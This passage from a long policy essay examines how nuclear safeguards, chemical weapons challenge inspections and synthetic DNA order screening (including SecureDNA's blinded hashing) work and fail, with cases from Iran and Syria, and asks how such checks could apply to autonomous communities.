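A state that adopts the protocol must declare much more, including its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, workshops that make centrifuge parts, and research on the fuel cycle even where it uses no nuclear material. Theoretical and basic research remain exempt. The state also reports exports of specialised equipment and of reactor materials such as heavy water and very pure graphite. Inspectors can ask to visit a declared location at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if they are already working on the same site. At a site like Tuwaitha, they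 could now ask to see the building next door that afternoon. The state may shield unrelated secrets during the visit, which is called managed access.

Inspectors were already taking environmental samples at places they could enter, and the protocol lets them do so at many more. They wipe a surface with a cloth and send the cloth to a laboratory. Enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that are hard to clean away completely, and the isotopes in a particle show how enriched the uranium is. The method resembles Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog because it detects uranium without revealing what people said in the room.

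An accurate reading can still mislead. In 2003, samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran said came from imported second-hand centrifuge parts. In 2005, the IAEA judged that the evidence tended to support this explanation for most of the particles.

To look for a secret plant, the agency has to know a lot about a country's ordinary industry. Its analysts now study satellite images, trade data and scientific papers, and evaluate the state as a whole. If they find no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity, the agency can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. That conclusion could be wrong if a secret plant were hidden well enough to leave no sign.

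A state that tells the IAEA more about itself may also face fewer inspections. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it may relax its checks at some declared facilities, since stolen material is less useful to a state that has nowhere secret to process it. The protocol also bars inspectors from checking the extra declarations mechanically or systematically, so they will never visit most of the listed buildings.

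Coverage remains uneven. In 2024 the IAEA drew conclusions of some kind for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had an outdated version of the agreement for states with little or no nuclear material, and that version suspends most of the usual checks. The five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises accept only limited safeguards.

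### Iran shuts the door

Iran applied the Additional Protocol for several years without ratifying it, then stopped in February 2021. It also ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make its centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and stopped following a rule that requires a state to send the IAEA design information for a new facility as soon as it decides to build. The older version of the rule lets a state wait until about 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that without the protocol the agency cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

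The ordinary counting continued until June 2025. By then Iran had accumulated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent typical of weapons. At 60 per cent, that stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed to meet its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July. In September it agreed on procedures for new inspections, but it cancelled that agreement in November.

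The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the months that followed, inspectors got into only the Bushehr power plant, whose reactor runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. In June the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead. But in September the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with three allies, said that Iran had given inspectors no access to any declared facility since June.

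By November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to a confidential agency report cited in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency had not verified Iran's highly enriched uranium for 17 months, although its guidelines call for a check every month. Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspections. In early 2026 they showed regular traffic around the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of this uranium, but not what the vehicles were carrying. If inspectors return, they will have to find and measure everything again. If the total falls short, they may struggle to tell whether the rest is under rubble or in a secret store.

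Iran blames the attacks. It refuses to discuss resuming inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites, and it objects to a US reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reports Iran's argument that whatever inspectors learn will reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and could guide further strikes. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections at threatened or attacked sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

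This explanation is incomplete, because Iran had been restricting access for more than four years before the bombing began. The fear is still reasonable, since a record of where a state keeps its uranium would be valuable to anyone planning to bomb it. The copy problem that Trask and colleagues describe is rarely this dangerous.

The bombing also left the IAEA unable to say where the stock was, though inspectors had personally verified all but 8 of its 440.9 kilograms beforehand. If Alexander's UniGov burned a city, it would also risk destroying the evidence and ending the cooperation that produced it.

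### Proving that a warhead is genuine

When two nuclear-armed states agree to dismantle warheads, each needs to know that the other is not dismantling replicas. An inspector could tell by looking inside, but warhead designs are secret, and revealing them could help others build bombs. Engineers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which are sealed electronic instruments that measure the object and display only "valid" or "invalid". But each side then worries that the other has rigged the electronics to fake a result or steal the data.

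In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their illustration, Alice has two cups of marbles and wants to show Bob that they contain equal numbers without disclosing how many. Out of his sight, she fills two buckets, each with 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each.

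If each cup held 30 marbles and each bucket 70, Bob finds 100 in both buckets. He expected 100, so he learns nothing about how many each cup held. If Alice cheats with cups of 30 and 20, she can put 70 and 80 in the buckets, but she has to guess how Bob will pair them. Half the time she will guess wrong, and he will find 110 and 90. After five rounds, each with fresh buckets, her chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

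Warhead inspection uses neutrons instead of marbles. The warhead's owner, the host, sends a neutron beam through the object onto a set of detectors, and the denser parts block more of the neutrons. The host has privately preloaded the detectors with the negative of this pattern, with high counts where the warhead will block the beam and low counts where it will let neutrons through. For a genuine warhead, the preload and the new exposure add up to a flat reading, in which every detector shows the same total the beam would have produced with nothing in its way. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, compares this to laying a photograph over its negative, which gives a uniform grey.

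The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything about the warhead either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. If the target is N and neutrons passing through the warhead add r counts on average, the host preloads a Poisson count with mean N − r. The total then has mean N and variance N, whatever r is. The inspector could have generated the same figures on a computer without any warhead, so she learns nothing about its design from them.

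She also needs protection against a dishonest host. She chooses the angle of the objects and the energy of the beam, then randomly assigns the preloaded detectors to the objects, one of which is a reference warhead she already trusts. Suppose a host presents n objects, all fake except the reference, and prepares matching preloads for the fakes. The fraud succeeds if the one genuine preload happens to land on the reference, which has a probability of 1/n. Otherwise at least one object meets the wrong preload, and the test misses the mismatch with a probability of at most β. The chance of getting away with it is therefore at most:

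1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) puts this at 19 per cent for ten objects and β = 0.1. Three independent rounds of the test bring it below 1 per cent.

Philippe and colleagues built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, without any nuclear material. Two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under an aluminium hood stood in for the warhead. The team fired neutrons through the cubes at a row of seven glass tubes containing tiny superheated droplets in a gel. A neutron that strikes a droplet can make it expand into a visible bubble. The tubes have no electronics to tamper with, and they can be preloaded because the bubbles accumulate from one exposure to the next. The team ran each test ten times and added up the results, with a target total of 1,191 bubbles per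 tube.

The tests covered one object identical to the reference and four fakes. The test statistic sums the squared deviations from the target, each divided by its expected variance, so with seven tubes a genuine object should score about 7 on average. The p-value is the probability that a genuine object would give a reading at least as uneven.

| Object under the hood | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
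| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 0.47 |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | 133 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 18 | 0.013 |

The system easily detected the cruder fakes, but the aluminium substitution would have passed if the parties had agreed to reject only objects with a p-value below 0.01. A real cheat would probably try something equally subtle. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for such cases. They also recommend further research with higher counts, other neutron energies and real nuclear material. Their experiment used only one angle and one energy, so it supports the principle but doesn't show how well a full inspection would work.

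The procedure depends on a trustworthy reference. If the reference is a dummy, other dummies will match it and pass as real warheads. Philippe and colleagues suggest taking the reference from an active missile or other delivery system of the inspector's choice, where a state is unlikely to keep a fake. Both sides then have to make sure that nobody swaps it. Both also need to trust the equipment, so the inspector takes some of the detectors home for testing and has others re-exposed after the inspection, and each side measures the beam independently.

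The host must make sure the inspector gets only the bubble counts. If she could measure how radioactive the tubes had become, she might learn something about the secret preload. The method also protects only hosts who follow the procedure, since a fake object or a faulty preload leaves a pattern in the reading, which Glaser and his colleagues saw as a deterrent to cheating. Even an honest host can leak a little information. In the experiment, the preloads contained small errors and some noise from the earlier measurements of the reference. Over many inspections, that noise could reveal something about the design unless the host reduced it by taking more measurements.

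Even if the test works well, it covers only the warheads a state presents, and the state could hide others. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes software for tracking declared warheads. States commit to encrypted records, as if handing over sealed envelopes, and can later prove that the records satisfy the treaty without decrypting them. This makes it hard for a state to change its declaration afterwards, but a warhead it never recorded would still be hidden, as Iraq's magnets were.

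### From states to communities

Nuclear inspection would suit many autonomous communities, because most would have no nuclear material and little to declare. A community with a research reactor could let inspectors count the fuel without letting them into its homes or school. Even Kukathas's Federation of Liberty could allow this if the community agreed, since an invited inspector commits no aggression.

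But governments signed the safeguards agreements, whereas a community may never have agreed to the common framework. An enforcer would then have to choose between staying out and forcing its way in, and Iran shows how much knowledge a resentful host can withhold even when a treaty is still in force. A small, secretive community might also object less to a fuel count than to the Additional Protocol's wider declarations, such as a list of every building on a site and its use.

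The method works much less well when the forbidden thing is neither rare nor easy to measure. A pathogen multiplies, so a thief needs only a trace, and a laboratory's stock could match its records to the gram while someone grew more elsewhere. For AI, the nearest equivalent to enriched uranium may be advanced computer chips. The harm floor has no equivalent, because counting material cannot reveal a neglected child and inspectors have no reference family to compare with hers. Chemical weapons are an intermediate case, because inspectors can weigh and identify the ingredients, but ordinary factories use some of them by the tonne.

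## Chemical weapons inspection: short-notice access with limits on what inspectors see

Thiodiglycol, a solvent used in ink, is one chemical step away from mustard gas. Phosgene, which killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Such chemicals are cheap and widely traded, and private companies handle most of them, so possession alone is not a warning sign.

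The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts if someone means to harm people with it in a way the convention forbids. The convention has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply.

Verifying what a chemical is used for is much harder than verifying a weight of plutonium. Police may use tear gas against rioters, for example, but armies may not use it as a weapon. States declare which riot control chemicals they hold, but they don't have to accept regular inspections of their stocks. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) says that OPCW staff therefore cannot verify that states use these chemicals only for riot control. By then, laboratories had found tear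 gas in three sets of samples from the front line in Ukraine.

### Declarations and routine visits

The convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to making weapons.

| Category | Example | Inspections in 2025 |
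|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, a nerve agent | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | 49 |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | Urea, a fertiliser | 130 |

Companies report to their own government, which sends the OPCW a declaration. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, figures for the past year are due within 90 days of the year's end. Before each year begins, states must also declare the activities they expect to involve scheduled chemicals.

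The inspection figures in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) add up to 200 visits in 39 countries, less than a tenth of the nuclear inspectors' yearly total. The OPCW plans 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but it warned in March 2026 that rising costs and poor security might keep it from completing the 2026 plan.

According to India's National Authority CWC, a routine visit starts with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant's activities, safety rules and confidential areas. The inspectors can then question staff and examine records. The OPCW planned only six missions with chemical sampling for 2025, so most visits must have relied on observation and paperwork. Inspectors learn a good deal about a company's business, but a visit does not imply wrongdoing, since they come because of what the plant has declared. Like nuclear inspection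 in Iraq before 1991, routine visits miss secret plants because they cover only declared ones.

### Five days from notice to entry

The convention allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, govern these inspections. Both texts are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Any member state may request an inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not, and the other state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's staff cannot start one.

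The accusing state has to identify the site, the suspected breach and the grounds for suspicion. It sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council, which has 41 member states. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the whole Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, so all 31 votes would have to come from other states.

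No inspector may be a citizen of either country. The accuser may send an observer if the accused agrees, and the final report records any refusal. The inspectors then work to these deadlines:

| Time from the team's arrival in the country | Latest point for each step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before | The state learns which site is under suspicion |
| 12 hours after | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
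| 24 hours after | The state accepts the proposed boundary or suggests a wider one |
| 36 hours after | The team reaches the site and starts watching the exits |
| 108 hours after | The team gets access inside the boundary |

The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees. A state given the minimum notice can take up to five days from learning of the inspection to letting inspectors in. At a declared chemical plant, inspectors get access much sooner, within about 27 hours of landing. The slow timetable therefore applies mainly to undeclared sites, where a secret programme is most likely to be.

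During the delay, inspectors can take air, soil and water samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around the site, and they can inspect departing lorries. But they may not search people or private cars leaving the site. This limit matters little when they are looking for an army's stockpile, which may weigh many tonnes, but a small community may need far less. Aum Shinrikyo made sarin at its own compound near Mount Fuji, and in 1995 its members carried it onto the Tokyo subway in plastic bags and killed more than a dozen people.

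### What the site may cover up

Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the state over what they will see. Under managed access, the state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for scheduled chemicals and the substances they break down into. Like Garfinkel's sniffer dog, the analysis then detects what the inspectors are looking for without revealing anything else, such as a company's secret recipe.

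A test limited in this way to scheduled chemicals would miss poisons that are on no schedule, such as chlorine and epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog. The OPCW's Director-General confirmed in March 2026 that any use of epibatidine to kill would nonetheless count as use of a chemical weapon.

A state can also limit how many buildings the inspectors may enter but let them choose which ones. Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the team may enter five, which it must choose at random. If the evidence is in one building, the team has a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If there is evidence in four buildings, the chance of finding some rises to about 72 per cent. Random selection therefore works much better against a large programme than against one small laboratory.

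A state that gives less than full access must still make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion in some other way. It might lift part of a cover, let an inspector look into a room from the doorway, or admit one inspector instead of the whole team. It may invoke national security to protect a secret but not to hide a breach. The duty to try distinguishes managed access from a refusal, but a state could merely pretend to try. The inspectors can respond by describing in their report how far the state cooperated.

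Inspectors may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant, and the inspected state sees a draft of the report and can ask them to remove confidential details. These rules reduce the copy problem but don't solve it. The observer is a greater risk, because he works for the accusing state and may contact its embassy throughout the inspection.

### What Syria left out

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, and the OPCW's March 2026 review of its inspections mentions none. Syria would have been an obvious candidate. It joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people.

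Syria's declaration led to a good deal of disarmament. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared, and the declared chemicals shipped abroad in 2014 no longer exist. But the inspectors also found 26 problems with the declaration, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions, and had resolved only seven by May 2026. They could tell that the declaration was incomplete, but they didn't know where the undeclared material was.

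The attacks continued. OPCW investigators concluded in January 2026 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The team that identifies attackers had existed since 2018 but could not enter Syria until February 2025, two months after President Bashar al-Assad was overthrown.

The new government handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents, and experts from the old programme agreed to interviews. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information that over 100 others may have been involved. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Flatoff (2026) reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Ibrahim (2026) says in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from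 ousted regime*, an article for the Syrian state news agency, that inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs that August. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff's magazine that he still doesn't expect a completely accurate declaration.

Evidence can be lost during a delay even when the government cooperates. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Poor security delayed the inspectors' visit, and the OPCW asked the Syrian authorities not to move the cylinders. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials said they had been removed on 24 December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, where inspectors found parts that may have come from them. The removal may have been a mistake, and Syria opened an investigation, but a guilty state could deliberately remove and destroy evidence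 in the five days that a challenge inspection allows.

Chemical traces are harder to remove. Samples from decayed barrels buried at another site still contained a warfare agent in August 2025. Inspectors who arrive late are therefore more likely to prove that a programme existed than to recover all its weapons.

### Why no state has asked

One possible explanation is that the procedure deters cheating simply by existing. That could be true of some states, and successful deterrence would leave no trace. It did not deter Syria, which hid weapons for eleven years as a member. An unused procedure adds little to the chance of discovery, and the OPCW's own penalty for Syria was mild. It suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them after the change of government, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports.

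Governments often make accusations in public, though they may also want to avoid the political consequences of doing so. Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantanamo Bay. In February 2026 five European governments announced that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine. Benin, Chad and Mauritania questioned Sudan about reported chemical attacks in 2025, using a milder procedure under Article IX that gives the accused state ten days to reply.

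Requesting an inspection, rather than just making an accusation, adds the risk of being publicly wrong. The accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can present the result as proof of innocence. The Council may consider charging an abusive accuser for the visit. Governments may also fear that a rival would retaliate by demanding to see their own military bases. They rarely admit to such motives, so there is little evidence for this explanation, but it fits their behaviour better than deterrence does.

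The accuser also needs to know where to look. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. They clearly had sites to name. However, another inspection might have achieved little, because a special decision in 2013 had already given inspectors wide rights to visit suspected sites in Syria, and Assad's government had spent years misleading them.

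### What a community could ask for

An autonomous community suspected of making nerve gas could reasonably ask for many of the same protections. The accuser would have to state its grounds, no inspector could come from a rival community, and the team would look only for evidence of the alleged breach. The community could cover its shrines and read the draft report, and if the accusation was malicious, it could ask that the accuser pay. But wherever it refused access, it would have to answer the suspicion some other way. The enforcer would need to arrive faster than the OPCW does and to search departing cars, because a few litres can be enough for an attack.

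The convention also accommodates private owners' rights by requiring a state to allow as much access as it can, taking into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. Under the American implementing law of 1998, officials must first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, officials need an administrative warrant for a routine visit and a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. A judge can grant the criminal warrant only on probable cause, meaning solid grounds to expect evidence of a crime. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets a minister authorise entry without going to a judge.

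A warrant protects a community from searches based on rumour, but the judge has to see the evidence, which a foreign government may want to keep secret. If the judge turns the request down, the United States must still offer the inspectors another way to resolve the suspicion. The American law also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right that Article IX does not contain. If every community could write itself such an exception, each could choose whether to be bound by the common framework.

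The OPCW has to wait for an accusation before it can inspect an undeclared site. A community enforcer could avoid this problem by choosing some such sites at random. A visit would then not imply suspicion, and nobody would have to reveal a source or risk a feud with a neighbour. But most of the people disturbed would be innocent, and a small laboratory would probably go unvisited for years. Random visits would be even less effective against pathogens, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

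## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Like the chemical treaty, it bans activities according to their purpose, but no organisation is responsible for checking compliance. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then ran a secret germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

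### Why the treaty has no inspectors

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the measures would not catch cheats, because vaccine plants and ordinary laboratories use much the same equipment as a weapons programme. It also argued that visits would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. It is hard to meet both objections, because inspectors who see enough to find a hidden programme will also see more secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop them.

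In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group with seven topics, one of them compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) records that by August 2026 delegates had marked 93.5 per cent of the group's draft report as agreed or close to it. But the passages on compliance mostly settle what later talks about verification might cover, so agreement on the whole report would still not produce inspectors. The group's mandate ends after a final five-day session in December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

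### The supplier as a checkpoint

Companies that make DNA can fill part of this gap without a treaty, because researchers who need a particular gene usually buy it. The customer sends a sequence written in the four letters of DNA, and the company makes and ships the molecule. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, about 70 per cent of them in the United States, China and the European Union. It also reports that an assessment of more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets, found none as promising as DNA synthesis. A DNA order shows who the customer is and what they want to make, while an order for pipettes reveals almost nothing about their intended use.

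DNA suppliers began screening orders voluntarily. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat (EBRC, *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis*, 2022). Such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but the story drew attention to how little suppliers checked. In 2009 five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) and agreed on a common procedure.

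IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* describes a method in which software compares each order with a public database of known sequences and finds the closest match. If that match comes from a dangerous pathogen, the company's specialists review the order and judge whether it is a threat, because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. Companies use different lists of dangerous sequences. According to IFP, no government has issued a sufficiently detailed standard, although a voluntary consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

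The company also checks the customer. An employee looks at publications, institutional affiliations and sanctions lists, and may ask the customer's biosafety officer whether the work is authorised. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so a human check adds 7 to 20 per cent to the cost of a first order, and an AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

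For an autonomous community, the customer check is probably the more troublesome part of screening. A university biologist passes easily, but a self-taught plant breeder in a religious colony may have no publications or institutional affiliation, and could be refused a harmless order. Still, screening doesn't require anyone to enter the colony, and a company that declines to sell uses no force.

### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

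Both the orders and the list of hazards used to screen them may need to be kept secret. An order may contain a drug company's trade secret, which the company loses control of if the supplier passes the sequence to an outside screening service. The list may be particularly sensitive if it includes threats that scientists have only just recognised, because it could then become one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin.

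SecureDNA, a free system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, compares the order with the list without either side seeing the other's data. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes the design. SecureDNA's creators include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the inventors of the RSA encryption method.

The supplier's software first cuts the order into short overlapping fragments. An order of 1,000 letters yields 971 fragments of 30 letters each (1,000 − 30 + 1). The hazard database holds fragments of the same kind from controlled pathogens and other dangerous viruses, and some variants that should work in the same way. Its makers remove fragments that also occur in harmless organisms. They therefore make most of the biological judgements in advance, and the computers only have to look for exact matches.

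The system then turns each fragment into a code using a hash, a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Hashing alone would give little protection, because anyone who held the codes could hash large numbers of known sequences and see which ones matched. SecureDNA therefore mixes a secret key into the hash and keeps the key on separate keyservers.

The supplier needs the keyservers' help to compute a code but does not want them to see the fragment, so its software blinds the fragment first. As a toy example of blinding, suppose the fragment is the number 2 and the result of every calculation is replaced by its remainder on division by 23.

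1. The supplier picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8.
2. The keyserver, whose secret key is 5, computes 8⁵, which leaves a remainder of 16, and sends back 16.
3. The supplier removes its blinding by computing 16⁴, which leaves 9. (The fourth power cancels the third because 3 × 4 = 12, and the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.)

The answer, 9, is also the remainder of 2⁵, so the supplier now has the fragment coded with the server's key. The server received only an 8, which a different fragment combined with a different random number could also have produced. Real systems use numbers so large that the supplier cannot work out the key from the reply.

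A thief who stole the key from a single keyserver could decode both the orders and the hazard list, so Baum and colleagues split the key. In their example, five servers hold one share each, and any three can compute a code together without assembling the whole key. The servers renew their shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a thief would have to break into three of them between renewals. The servers also limit how many fragments anyone can process, which prevents a user from reconstructing the hazard list by trying sequence after sequence. Drexler's query budget works the same way.

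Finally, the supplier sends its codes to the database, which compares them with the coded hazards and returns "accepted", "alert" or "denied". The database also sends a signed and dated certificate stating how many fragments it checked and which version of the hazard list it used. The supplier can later use the certificate to prove that it screened the order.

Even an order that matches nothing reveals its length to the database, and possibly whether other customers have ordered some of the same fragments. A match also reveals which hazard is involved. The supplier sees the entire order, since it has to make the DNA. In 2024, keeping the hazard list secret was still mostly a provision for the future, because all the hazards on it were already public.

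Some laboratories need dangerous sequences, for example to develop a vaccine against bird flu. A local biosafety officer can approve a list of permitted pathogens for such a laboratory, and its staff then prove their identity with a physical key or a one-time code. The head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact receive a notice of each exempted order. A national body authorizes the officer through a chain of certificates. A self-governing community could run its own approvals this way if the outside authority trusted its officer. Commercial services already vet researchers who have no biosafety officer.

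### How often it raises a false alarm

Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces of DNA that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made, 67 million letters in all. It denied 0.41 per cent of the genes, which would be about 600 across the whole sample. The researchers found no random false alarms, because every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it matched. About 6 million of the letters encoded computer data and had no biological purpose, and none of those orders triggered an alarm.

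That is impressive, but it measures only whether the software recognised the sequence correctly. The orders were real and presumably almost all came from legitimate customers, so the share of innocent orders denied is close to 0.41 per cent, though exemptions would let many of the denied customers through. Baum and colleagues expect fewer than 100 first-pass denials a day worldwide. The maker of FAST-NA Scanner, a commercial tool, advertises a false positive rate below 2 per cent, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

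A rate of 0.41 per cent would be a serious problem for Bostrom's Panopticon. It is tolerable for SecureDNA because the system screens orders for only one product, and an innocent customer usually suffers only a delay. SecureDNA is also cheap. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of server hardware could handle all the world's DNA synthesis for five years, while the Panopticon's freedom tags would cost more than $1 trillion a year. The comparison slightly understates SecureDNA's cost, since the $50,000 excludes the suppliers' computers and the checks on customers.

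### Who screens and who must

Baum and colleagues cite an estimate that IGSC members account for 80 per cent of global DNA synthesis. A few large suppliers make much of the DNA, so the share of companies that screen may not be 80 per cent. IFP wants 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030 and considers present coverage inadequate.

Tests of suppliers support that view, though outsiders cannot examine most of the tests. IFP mentions a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. Other researchers hotly disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies reached the same general conclusion. IFP's authors worked on one of these and reviewed two others, and they say the studies remain unpublished partly to avoid exposing specific weaknesses. A study in *Science* found that screening software could miss some dangerous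 sequences, and the researchers worked with the software's makers on a patch.

If IFP's target were met, with 80 per cent of companies screening and 90 per cent of those doing it well, an order placed with a random company would escape a working check 28 per cent of the time. That is far more than the miss rate of one in 800,000 that Bostrom's worst case would require. IFP replies that, besides blocking orders, suppliers can report suspicious customers, and the risk of a report deters others. It points to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced the device, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars did.

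The comparison with LoJack is only partly convincing. Car thieves want money and will give up if the odds worsen, whereas Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may accept great personal risk, though even they would want to avoid arrest before finishing. IFP's own model also shows less benefit from partial adoption than LoJack did. The benefit is almost nil if only 10 or 20 per cent of companies screen, and it rises quickly only above 50 or 60 per cent.

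Voluntary screening struggles to reach that level because a careful company bears the cost while everyone else gets most of the benefit. In *The Scientist*, the head of one supplier calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system". FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that leaders of American DNA companies joined the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in asking Congress to make screening mandatory.

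The United States has gone furthest, by attaching conditions to research funding. A framework issued in 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that attested that they screened orders. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Suppliers that sell to these researchers must check every order of 50 letters or more with software that a federal agency has tested. They must also check who is buying, tell the authorities about any order the software flags, and keep their records for at least eight years. Researchers who buy from other suppliers can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, and two bills that would extend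 screening to the whole market were still pending in November 2026.

Such conditions can affect suppliers outside the country that sets them. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. A common framework could use similar conditions to influence communities that refuse inspectors but need outside suppliers or money.

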